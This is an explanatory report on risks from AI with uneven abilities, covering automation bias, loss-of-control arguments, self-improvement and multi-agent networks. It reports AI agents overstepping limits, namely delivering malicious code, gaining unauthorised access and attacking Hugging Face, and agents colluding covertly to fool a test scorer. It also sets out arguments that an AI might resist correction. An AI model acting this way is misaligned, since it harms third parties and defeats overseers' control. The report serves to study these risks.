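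The timing of the reminder seems to matter. Once an attack was well under way, Mythos 5 stopped by itself in 2% of replays, and in only 5% when Anthropic edited the record to show that the developers were real. Anthropic suggests that the model had built up "momentum". Momentum might also explain why AISI's additions had so little effect, since they came just before the malicious submission. The evidence suggests that the main cause was motivation, and that a failure to stop and think played a smaller part.

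AISI also tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking exercises to see whether the behaviour was limited to one incident. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main explanation in its reasoning when it didn't.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
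| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because it met or expected practical obstacles, so a more skilled model with the same tendencies might have gone ahead. In this respect, uneven ability makes a model safer. Morris and colleagues suggest that a system with very uneven abilities may pose less risk of escaping human control than one with more even abilities, because it still needs people to make up for its gaps. The incident is therefore weak evidence for a danger peculiar to savant systems.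 A system with the same motivation that was better than people at everything would be more dangerous, because it would be better at deceiving the maintainer.

The newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5, but it is unclear why. Anthropic suggests that improved training may have helped, while AISI can't rule out that the models behaved well because they suspected a test. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of the simulated runs that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it acts as people intend). The newer models considered this much more often. GPT-6 Astra's performance is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it concluded that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

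### Trust in the wrong places

Misplaced trust depends more directly on uneven abilities. It arises when people see a system do well in one area and then rely on it in another where it fails. They would soon stop consulting a system that was bad at everything, and they could safely rely on one that was good at everything. Morris and colleagues expect users to overestimate a model's weakest abilities after seeing its strongest.

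The phrase "jagged frontier" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023), an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who used it completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated over 40% better. The researchers also chose a business problem on which GPT-4 was likely to give a convincing but wrong answer. About 84% of consultants without AI solved it, compared with 60 to 70% of those with AI. The problem didn't look harder than the others, so the consultants had no obvious warning that GPT-4 might get it wrong.

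Later models would probably solve that problem, but newer experiments have found the same kind of reliance elsewhere. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose six cases with a chatbot's advice. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73%, compared with 85% for those who received correct advice. All 44 had recently taken a course on AI that included how to check its answers. Because the researchers planted the errors, the experiment shows how doctors respond to bad advice, not how often chatbots give it.

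For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected nearly 19,000 examples of how people who had seen a model answer one question changed their beliefs about whether it would get another right. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models sometimes did worse on the questions that people would choose to give them, because their good answers had made people too confident.

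Users may also fail to benefit from what a model knows. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., 2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios. The models working alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than a group using whatever other sources they liked. Users often left out important details, and the models didn't always ask for them. A model can therefore do well on a medical knowledge exam and still be weak at interviewing patients, which the exam doesn't test.

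### An economic model of jaggedness

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) works out how much an AI's uneven abilities harm users who can't see which tasks it does badly. He imagines tasks arranged along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI has the right answers at scattered points and estimates the answers in between, so it is most likely to make a large error in the middle of a wide gap.

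If the right answer varies randomly along the line at a rate σ², the expected squared error, averaged across a gap of length *L*, is σ²*L*/6. Suppose the AI has the right answer at λ points per unit of length, placed at random, so the average gap is 1/λ long. A randomly chosen task is more likely to fall in a wide gap than a narrow one, just as a passenger who turns up at random is more likely to arrive during a long wait between buses. The gap around a user's task is therefore 2/λ long on average, and the expected squared error is σ²/(3λ), twice the σ²/(6λ) expected in a gap of average length.

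If developers double the number of known points, the average error halves. But the widest gaps stay as wide relative to the average gap, so a better model can be proportionally just as uneven.

Gans also shows the value of knowing where a model is reliable. Suppose using an AI saves 10 units of work per task, but its errors add 2 units on half of the tasks and 22 on the rest. Someone who can't tell these tasks apart would lose 2 units per task on average by using the AI, so they should avoid it. Someone who can tell them apart would use it only on the first half and save 8 units on each of those tasks.

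The users in this model are rational and know the AI's average quality, so their losses come from missing information, not from excessive trust. In the experiments by Dell'Acqua, Vafa and Qazi and their colleagues, people also trusted AI too much. Real losses could therefore be larger than the model implies, at least until users learn where a system fails.

Morris and colleagues suggest showing users a model's profile of strengths and weaknesses, or having the model display a warning when a request falls in a weak area. They admit that this information might confuse people. It would also need frequent updates, because a profile can change with every new release.

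### Dependence and human agency

Schneider worries more about a gradual, unnoticed loss of human agency than about single bad decisions. By agency she means people's capacity to think and choose for themselves. Chatbots invent facts, have biases and give answers that users can't trace to their sources, yet people increasingly treat them as advisers and companions and tell them private things. Social media companies already know how to hold attention and reinforce beliefs by provoking emotion, and Schneider fears that chatbot makers will combine these methods with detailed knowledge of each user. If little changes, she expects people to hand over more of their intellectual work, withdraw from human relationships and become easier to manipulate.

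Some experiments support parts of this argument. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) studied nearly a thousand secondary school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot scored 48% higher during practice than those without AI, but 17% lower on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave teacher-designed hints largely avoided this harm. The harm therefore depended on how students used the model, and even a chatbot that made no mistakes could have let them avoid learning.

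The evidence on companionship is less clear. Fang and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people for four weeks. Those who used a chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, so the pattern may arise because lonely people talk to chatbots more.

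Schneider's argument combines two problems that would need different remedies. The first is that people who rely on a flawed adviser pick up its errors, which better models would reduce. The second is that people lose the habit of thinking for themselves, or are manipulated by a company that knows their weaknesses. This could get worse as chatbots improve, because people would have more reason to consult them. Savant systems pose both problems, while a superintelligence might pose only the second, in a stronger form.

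### How often incidents happen

Incident reports show that a kind of harm can happen, and often how it happened and what stopped it. Estimating how often it happens also requires counting the uses in which nothing went wrong, and the rate depends heavily on which uses one counts.

AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 1 in 12. For Mythos 5 alone, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports 9 of 43, or about 1 in 5. These high rates come from one unusually permissive exercise, and some runs had faulty instructions. The 19 actions were also not independent, since most were part of one agent's sustained effort.

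Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other people's systems. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity for more cases and found none as severe. Four in 481 million is about 1 in 120 million, but most of those records gave a model no opportunity to do anything similar, and many came from training or testing instead of everyday use. Anthropic had earlier searched about 141,000 records of hacking tests in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. It found three of the four cases, or 1 in 47,000, and missed the fourth because it overlooked some records.

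These figures don't measure the risk to an ordinary user, whose chatbot has its safeguards switched on and usually has no reason to attack anyone. They also can't show whether uneven abilities make incidents more likely. To find out, researchers would have to compare models with different ability profiles but similar motivation, doing the same tasks under the same safeguards. Morris and colleagues call for research on how jaggedness relates to real-world risk.

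## Arguments and surveys on loss of control to a superintelligence

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines loss of control as advanced AI coming to operate outside human control, "with no clear path to regaining control". People who fear superintelligence expect that one day nobody will be able to stop it. Loss of control in this sense has never happened. When Mythos 5 attacked an outside project, the project's human maintainer could still refuse its code. The case for expecting loss of control therefore rests on argument, trends in weaker systems and expert opinion.

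### The argument step by step

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains the best-known version of the argument. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem* (2024), from the organisation where Yudkowsky and Soares work, predicts an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade. The standard argument has four steps:

1. **Broad superiority.** Somebody builds an AI that is better than people at virtually everything that matters for gaining and keeping power, including science, strategy, persuasion and hacking.
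2. **Different goals.** The AI pursues something other than what people want. Developers don't write goals into a modern AI. They reward good results during training, and the AI may learn to pursue something that merely tended to accompany the reward.
3. **Resistance to correction.** An AI is unlikely to achieve its goal if people switch it off or change the goal. If it understands this, it has a reason to prevent both, to gather resources, and to behave well until it is strong enough to win.
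4. **Loss of control.** The AI outmanoeuvres everyone who tries to stop it, and people can't undo the result.

Bostrom supports the step about different goals by arguing that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. This shows that a superintelligence could have harmful goals, but not that it probably would. Evidence from training gives some reason to expect harmful goals. In *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) cite game-playing programs that learned to collect points instead of doing what the points were meant to reward. They also imagine an AI that manages electricity for two towns and, because nobody told it not to, takes power from a third.

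Mythos 5 is better evidence because it attacked even when it could say that the attack would harm a real person. But it was pursuing a task people had given it, and the incident provides little evidence about whether it would resist being switched off.

The steps require different properties:

| Step | Generality | Autonomy | One decisive skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad superiority | Needed as stated | Not needed | Might replace breadth |
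| Different goals | Not needed | Needed, because the system must pursue goals | Not enough |
| Resistance to correction | Some needed, to understand that people can intervene | Needed | Not enough |
| Loss of control | Depends on people's defences | Needed | Enough if people have no defence against it |

The step about resistance to correction does not apply to a chess engine or KataGo. Such a system may have learned a flawed goal, but it has no representation of off switches or the people who use them. A savant system could meet the conditions of every step if its strengths included the skills that decide the conflict and its weaknesses didn't get in the way.

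Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed the background assumptions in this debate and note that such arguments treat AI as a potentially autonomous agent that seeks power. Someone who rejects that assumption can accept that AI will surpass people at everything and still deny that it will take control.

### How much superiority is enough

Bostrom divided broad superiority into six "superpowers", all of which a full superintelligence would have: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economic productivity. He thought it unclear whether a system could have some of them for long without gaining the rest. In particular, he noted that a system able to improve its own intelligence could use that ability to gain the others.

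Yudkowsky and Soares also begin with broad superiority but require less of it. According to If Anyone Builds It, the takeover story in their book starts with AIs only slightly smarter than people. Such an AI must still beat top humans at all but a few difficult tasks, so a savant system would qualify if its deficits were minor, but not if it couldn't plan.

AISafety.info, an educational site about AI risk, describes a possibility that requires even less capability. It defines "uncontrollable AI" as AI that can get around any measures people take to correct its decisions or restrict its influence. Hacking skill might be enough if it made the AI practically impossible to shut down or remove from the internet, and skill at manipulating people might also be enough.

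The Conficker worm, an ordinary piece of malicious software with no intelligence, infected millions of computers from 2008 onwards and survived on some for more than a decade, but it did not take power from anyone. An AI that spread in the same way and kept finding new security flaws would be far harder to remove, and might meet the Singapore definition of loss of control. To take power from humanity, it would also have to obtain resources and respond to whatever people did next, which requires planning.

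A similar argument applies to manipulation. In the voting experiments by Lin and colleagues, chatbots moved opinions by a few points, which is far from controlling people. But an AI trying to escape might need to persuade only one person with the right password, and the average effect on thousands of voters is a poor guide to whether it could.

A 2026 proposal would reserve the term "overwhelming superintelligence" for AI that could defeat humanity as a whole. Its supporters point out that people increasingly use "superintelligence" for systems that are superhuman at some tasks and unreliable at others. They would rather give the most dangerous kind of AI a clumsy name that nobody else wants to use than keep arguing over what "superintelligence" means. Some critics reply that Bostrom's definition already excludes the weaker systems, and that there is no reason to give up a good term because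 marketers use it loosely.

A stronger objection is that whether an AI overwhelms humanity depends on humanity's defences as well as the AI's intelligence. A moderately capable system might lose to a well-prepared world but could win if people noticed it late or used only a fraction of their power against it. "Takeover-capable AI", one of the suggested alternatives, is a better term for such a system because it doesn't imply any particular level of intelligence.

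Critics also want to separate AI that people can't control from AI that could build an uncontrollable system if it obtained enough computing power. People may still be able to contain the second kind by guarding the computers it would need, so using one label for both would obscure a useful safeguard.

### Intelligence without goals

Aguirre argues that AI is most dangerous when it combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, so developers can make it much safer by leaving out any one of the three. He expects that a system with all three would have every incentive to improve itself further and that people could not meaningfully control it. Even if it reliably did what its owners wanted, he adds, many dangers would remain, because the owners might use it to dominate everyone else.

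The uncontrollable-AI view conflicts with this account, since an autonomous hacking system could be narrow and still impossible to remove. Joe Carlsmith's account of power-seeking AI falls between the two. According to AISafety.info, Carlsmith's three conditions are that a system is more powerful than people at important tasks, makes plans to pursue goals, and understands its strategic situation relative to humans. A system can meet these conditions without being better than people at everything. They describe a dangerous savant system more precisely than the word "general" does, because they specify which abilities it must have.

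Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, focuses on autonomy. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations, answer questions and estimate its own uncertainty, but would have no goals in the world. Such a system could be superhuman at understanding and still have no reason to resist correction. It could also check the actions other AIs propose, estimating how likely each is to cause harm and blocking those that are too risky.

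Bengio's proposal addresses the right step in the argument but has two weaknesses. First, developers would have to ensure that training for accurate answers did not give the system hidden goals. Second, someone could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out its answers, much as developers already do with chatbots. The approach could therefore give careful developers a safer system without stopping careless ones from turning it into an agent.

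### From savant to superintelligence

Classifying a system as a savant would offer little reassurance if it could quickly become a superintelligence. A system superhuman mainly at AI research might remove its own deficits or design a successor without them. AISafety.info calls an AI with enough programming ability to start this process a "seed AI", and notes that it might not qualify as an AGI at first. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) counts both editing its own files and building an entirely new system as recursive self-improvement by an AI.

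This route doesn't need an autonomous AI. People at a company could choose the experiments, approve each new model and repeat the process until they had a superintelligence. Autonomy becomes essential only later, when the superintelligence would have to resist correction.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a similar progression, in which AI becomes very good at programming, then at AI research under human direction, and finally at running whole research projects. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at leading companies.

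Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who took part came through recommendations or professional contacts, so their numbers don't represent the whole field. But the concern extends beyond that group. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that automated research could advance AI faster than people can understand or control it. Contributors to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) include Bengio, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

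AI is already speeding up its own development. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, studied internal company data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

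METR also measures a model's "time horizon", which is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold per year. Publicly available models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

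These results support the first part of the route by showing that AI can speed up AI research before it is superhuman at everything. They provide less evidence about whether such research will repair a savant system's weaknesses. Progress is easiest on well-specified tasks because researchers can score each attempt. A weakness that nobody knows how to measure, such as poor judgement about which problems matter, is harder to remove through training.

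The main counter-argument is that AI's weakest ability limits how much it can speed up research. Suppose a research project takes people 100 days, and AI can do 90 days' worth of the work 100 times faster. The project now takes 10.9 days, because people still need ten days for the rest. Even infinitely fast AI couldn't bring it below ten days. Genewein and colleagues argue more broadly that growth in finite systems usually meets obstacles and levels off, though nobody knows when this will happen to automated AI research.

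But a bottleneck slows research only while it lasts. If AI learned to do nine of the ten remaining days of work at the same speed, the project would take about two days instead of 10.9. A savant system's progress might therefore look modest for a long time and then jump when developers removed one deficit. Relying on any particular weakness to last would be risky. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) observes that AI researchers now struggle to name a concrete task that AI surely won't be able to do soon.

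KataGo suggests a different limit, because training against itself left it with a weakness that other programs had to expose. An AI system that does AI research might likewise pass a blind spot on to its successors because it wouldn't test for it. That could delay a superintelligence with no significant deficits, but it might also produce an extremely powerful savant system with undiscovered flaws, and neither result would necessarily be safer.

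The speed of the process also affects the risk. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that automation may speed up AI capabilities relative to safety research and society's ability to respond. Many of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies to keep their best research models for internal use. If so, people who judge AI by public products could miss the transition.

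### A survey of "high narrow" and "high general" AI

Surveys seldom ask experts to compare kinds of advanced AI. One exception is a questionnaire whose guide, *Definitions for Conditions*, distinguishes "high narrow" from "high general" systems. High narrow AI reaches human or superhuman level at most tasks, but each system works only in its own domain, as in Drexler's account of AI services. High general AI is as capable as people in all domains and can improve itself until it becomes a superintelligence.

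The questionnaire belongs to the study by Kilian and colleagues. Kilian's call for participants, *AI Alternative Futures*, describes the same 14 topics and 47 possible conditions as the published study, and most of the definitions closely match those in the study's appendix. For the study, Kilian and colleagues renamed high general AI "AGI" and high narrow AI "AI ecology". They also redefined high narrow AI as an ecosystem of interacting systems that adapt and evolve, reaching human and superhuman ability across several domains.

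Kilian and colleagues recruited participants from universities, AI companies, risk organisations, defence and intelligence, and online forums about AI safety. They received 79 responses about how likely each condition was and 42 about its impact on society and security. The table gives average scores from 0 to 1. A high impact score means harm. Ideal governance scored lowest, at 0.12, and a sudden jump to superintelligence scored highest, at 0.88.

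| Future level of AI | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Low: about as capable as in 2022 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Moderate: increasingly powerful and general | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| AI ecology (high narrow) | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| AGI (high general) | 0.74 | 0.51 |

Respondents rated AGI as much more harmful than the narrow alternative, but somewhat less likely. This fits the view that generality adds to the danger. However, the survey can't isolate the effect of generality because its definition of AGI also included self-improvement to superintelligence, which could account for much of the difference by itself.

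Kilian and colleagues asked participants to judge each condition independently, so the likelihood scores, which add up to 2.06, aren't shares of a single probability either. AI ecology received a lower harm score than AI that hardly improves. Some respondents may have expected AI ecology to make the world safer, and others may have misunderstood the question.

The change in wording probably confused respondents. The worksheet for *AI Alternative Futures* described the narrow option as human to superhuman level "in narrow domains", which is quite different from an evolving ecosystem. A second call for participants, *Scenario mapping advanced AI risk request for participation*, announced revised definitions and framing and listed only 13 topics and 43 conditions. In a comment on the project, Kilian called the survey "rather ambiguous". The results are therefore weak evidence even about what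 these respondents believed.

None of the four options describes a savant system. High narrow AI is a collection of specialized systems, and high general AI has no weak domains, so a respondent worried about a single broad but uneven system could not record that concern.

### Other surveys

In an older survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) questioned four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 about human-level AI, which the survey called "high-level machine intelligence", and superintelligence. The experts expected superintelligence to follow human-level AI in less than 30 years. The survey treated the two as successive levels, so its results can't show whether experts expected a long savant stage between them.

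More recent surveys mostly distinguish kinds of harm rather than kinds of system. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports on a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks and placed dangerous capabilities among the five likely sources of the most severe harm over the next five years. A model can have such capabilities without being a superintelligence, so this result is relevant to savant systems, although the study's questions didn't name them.

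Survey questions about catastrophe usually don't specify the kind of AI. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. When the organisers of a Harvard event put a similar question to their audience, the median answer was between 40% and 60%. People who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most, so the gap shows how much a result can depend on who answers.

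Survey results also depend on how the question is asked. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers to say in their own words what worried them most about AI. Most did not name an existential threat. This is consistent with the 2023 result, because someone who sees a 5% chance of extinction may still worry more about misinformation or job losses that seem almost certain.

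*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* comes closer to testing the standard argument, because it asked researchers to compare five specific scenarios. "Other scenarios" received the highest median probability, at 20%. Respondents' median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Specialists who take the danger seriously don't agree that it will come from a single superintelligence, as the standard argument holds.

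### What argument and opinion can establish

An argument can show that a conclusion follows from its premises and identify which premise to examine, but it can't supply a probability for loss of control without further evidence about each step. Better categories can make the dispute clearer, but agreeing on definitions won't settle it alone. *Why They Disagree* (2025) classified the sources of disagreement about existential risk and found that about 40% of root disagreements concerned what causes what, and 26% concerned forecasts. Definitions accounted for only about 3% of all points of disagreement.

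Expert estimates vary widely. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Evan Hubinger, who tests the alignment of Anthropic's models, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026). Nobody can check the accuracy of these estimates the way weather forecasters check theirs, by comparing thousands of forecasts with the weather, so a precise figure expresses how worried an expert is rather than a measured risk.

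Experts' forecasts of AI progress have a poor record as well. In 2022, respondents to Kilian and colleagues' survey thought AI able to do most human cognitive tasks was more likely to arrive in 20 to 40 years than in under 20. Four years later, that forecast looks much too slow. This is a reason to distrust confident claims that superintelligence is far away, but it doesn't show that experts also underestimate the chance of losing control.

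Researchers can test parts of the argument on existing systems by checking whether training produces unintended goals, whether a model resists correction when it has the chance, and whether AI research removes old weaknesses. Good results would be only partly reassuring. *Who Can Say No?* endorses an international scientific panel's conclusion that stopping a July 2026 incident at OpenAI doesn't show that people can control more capable systems. A failure in a weaker model also doesn't prove that better methods will fail later. Nobody can directly test whether people would keep control of a superintelligence without first building one that they might be unable to stop.

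## Evidence on risks from many connected AI systems

Schneider argues, in what she calls the Global Brain Argument, that loss of control might come from a network of AI services, none of them superintelligent. The usual argument about loss of control concerns a single superintelligent machine.

### The Global Brain Argument

The argument has four premises:

1. AI keeps improving until hyperintelligent systems exist, whether savant systems or superintelligences.
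2. One or more of these systems is a global brain, an integrated network that spans the internet and includes or cooperates with leading apps and search engines.
3. People become "dynamical nodes" in this network, meaning parts that both send it information and respond to what it sends back.
4. If the other premises hold, these people are part of a global brain.

Schneider concludes that people who are "wired in" become part of a global brain. Someone scrolling through a social media feed is a dynamical node because the feed adapts to the person while the person reacts to it, unlike a beach camera that only transmits pictures. A phone is enough, so the argument doesn't depend on brain implants.

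She thinks the first premise is already true because chatbots are savant systems, and the third because social media platforms already hold their users in feedback loops. She is unsure about the second, because governments may run secret networks whose abilities outsiders can't observe, and even public networks may have hidden capacities. In January 2025 she expected the second premise to be true within five to ten years, if it wasn't already.

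These verdicts aren't quite consistent. As worded, her third premise is that people become nodes in a global brain, which can't happen unless one exists. Her evidence supports the weaker claim that people are in feedback loops with AI services that might grow into a global brain.

Her working definition of a global brain is a hyperintelligent artificial system that meets five criteria:

- It is a complex adaptive system, like an economy or a flock of birds. Its parts adjust to one another without any one of them directing everything, and the whole can behave in ways that are hard to predict from the parts.
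- It draws on a significant amount of the internet's content.
- It has many of the human brain's capacities, such as attention, memory and prediction.
- Its parts include physical things such as data centres, sensors and people.
- Either it sets and pursues goals of its own, or an organisation controls it.

The last criterion separates an "autonomous" global brain, which might act against its owners' wishes, from one that is "leashed in" and would do what they wanted. Neither needs to be conscious. A leashed network could still be harmful, for example if its owner were a government that wanted to watch everybody. Schneider thinks a leashed network could also become autonomous over time, or have some autonomous parts while an organisation controls the rest.

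The criterion for a global brain leaves out networks that have no goals and no controller, even though they could do a lot of damage. For example, thousands of trading programs from different firms could crash a market by reacting to one another.

### Controlling and identifying a megasystem

Schneider uses "megasystem" to mean many connected AI services that together behave as one larger system. If one company owns all the services, it can at least change them. But a megasystem may also form from the services of competing companies, and then no company or government has authority over the whole. Schneider and Kyle Kilian call this the megasystem control problem.

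Aligning each AI system would not necessarily remove the risks that arise when systems are connected. Suppose one firm's assistant accurately summarises a customer's emails, and another firm's assistant pays every invoice in the summary. If an email contains a forged invoice, the second assistant will pay it, even though both assistants did their jobs. Neither firm would find the fault by testing its own product. Schneider compares this kind of testing to studying a single bird to explain how a flock moves.

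Her experimental evidence is limited. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek at OpenAI, competing teams of AIs learned to hoard objects that the other team could have used. This shows that interacting programs can develop tactics nobody planned, but one laboratory ran the whole game and could have stopped it at any time.

The network identification problem is that neither users nor specialists can tell where a network begins and ends. One app can belong to several networks, each of which uses its data differently, and some participants may be hidden. A regulator who suspected a dangerous megasystem would not know which services to test or switch off. The problem also makes Schneider's second premise hard to check, as she admits.

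### Patchwork AGI

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) proposes that general intelligence may first appear in a group of agents, none of which has it alone. The paper calls this patchwork AGI and cites Drexler's account of AI services as a precedent. In its example, a group of agents can produce a financial report even if no member could do so alone. One agent asks a second to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse the trend, then writes up the results.

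Their main reason for expecting this is economic. The best general model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper specialised agents and software to choose between them. Shared communication standards make it easier for these agents to find and use one another. General ability might then build up gradually, or appear suddenly when someone introduces a better program for distributing work among the agents.

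A hypothetical team illustrates what combining agents can and can't achieve. The team always gives a task to the member who is best at it. Each ability is scored on a scale where an average person gets 50.

| System | Mathematics | Planning | Reading images | Long-term memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 95 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Agent B | 35 | 80 | 25 | 15 |
| Agent C | 30 | 25 | 75 | 20 |
| Team | 95 | 80 | 75 | 20 |

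On the first three abilities, the team dominates the average person although no single member does. But no member has a good memory, so the team is still a savant system. Patchwork AGI therefore needs agents with different weaknesses. This is an obstacle if most agents run on similar language models, which tend to have the same strengths and weaknesses. Giving the agents different tools or adding people to the network can help. Tomašev and colleagues would count a network that hires people for narrow tasks as patchwork AGI in a weaker sense, as long as the AI agents set the objectives and coordinate the work.

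Such a network might become generally intelligent without anyone noticing. Tomašev and colleagues suggest checking whether groups of agents routinely solve tasks across a wide range of subjects that no member can solve alone, and looking for stable clusters of agents that communicate heavily. This would partly solve the network identification problem, but only for someone who could see the traffic between different companies' agents.

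Genewein and colleagues assume human-level AGI exists and list large collectives of agents as one of four routes from there to superintelligence, alongside larger models, new methods and AI that improves AI. The routes can operate together. If effective computing power grew tenfold a year for a decade, it would increase by a factor of 10 billion. For every copy of an AI system that can run today, it would then be possible to run 10 billion, which is more than the number of people alive.

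Unlike the scientific community, which Bostrom did not count as a superintelligence, a collective of AI agents could hold a real-time conversation by having one agent speak for the rest. But a very large collective would be superintelligent only if its members worked together well, and the evidence on whether AI agents do so is mixed.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest known case of agents organising themselves happened in July 2026. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a hacking test in which each had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but they fetched software from a shared store, and some noticed traces of other agents there. The agents turned part of the store into a message board.

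According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. Most hoped to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

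The agents divided up the work. One of them issued about a tenth of all the assignments posted on the board while it was active. Others agreed to experiments that risked failing their own task to give the group information. Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, stresses in a personal account, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, that the agents didn't free-ride. Free-riding is a common reason groups of people fail to act together. METR thinks the group reached some milestones that an equally capable agent working alone probably could not have reached, even with much more time.

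Within hours, members of the group had found a way to work out the hidden code for any task. They didn't rely on it, because they believed that the scorer would read their records and reject a code obtained by cheating. OpenAI had never set up such a check, but hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around it, and the message board helped spread the mistaken belief.

Coordination sometimes broke down too. One agent proposed a risky action, gave the others about 40 seconds to object and then went ahead. METR can't say how much the collaboration helped the agents and how much it distracted them. The investigators relied on AI to analyse the records, and they warn that its analysis may have made the agents look better coordinated than they were.

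Cotra thinks the incident was more than halfway from the test-cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover, which she imagines starting inside an AI company. In August 2026, she expected that within six months agents would be able to maintain a hidden operation there. She is expressing alarm with the "halfway" figure, since there is no agreed scale for distance to a takeover. Her comparison with the earlier cases is more informative. Those involved single agents editing tests or looking up answers, while this incident involved over a thousand agents working towards shared goals for days.

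The incident is also relevant to a safeguard proposed by Tomašev and colleagues, who would keep markets of AI agents inside insulated environments with controlled gateways to outside data. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be insulated from one another, but an ordinary software store was enough to connect them.

### Agents from rival companies

All or nearly all of the agents in the attack came from one developer. METR attributes about 95% of them to a single internal OpenAI model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents had similar tasks and the same reason to cheat, and they often understood messages that looked too cryptic for an outsider to understand. According to one researcher, OpenAI had also trained agents to collaborate in some circumstances. The case is therefore poor evidence that rival companies' systems would cooperate.

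OpenAI owned the agents and could end their runs, so this isn't a full example of the megasystem control problem either. But it does show that ownership isn't enough for control, because an owner also has to notice what its agents are doing. Identifying the network was hard even with the owner's help. The investigators had about 1,300 agent records and spent roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits on AI analysis. They estimate that they recovered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board, and found signs of communication elsewhere. If the agents had belonged to five companies, each company would have held only part of the record.

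Other companies' models can also coordinate without instructions. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which four agents did short arithmetic tasks with access to a shared store for intermediate results. Two of the agents each held half of a calculation, and nobody told them that others were using the store. Both agents reached the right answer in 49 of 50 runs in one version of the experiment and 47 of 50 in the other. When each agent had a private store instead, none of the 50 runs succeeded in either version.

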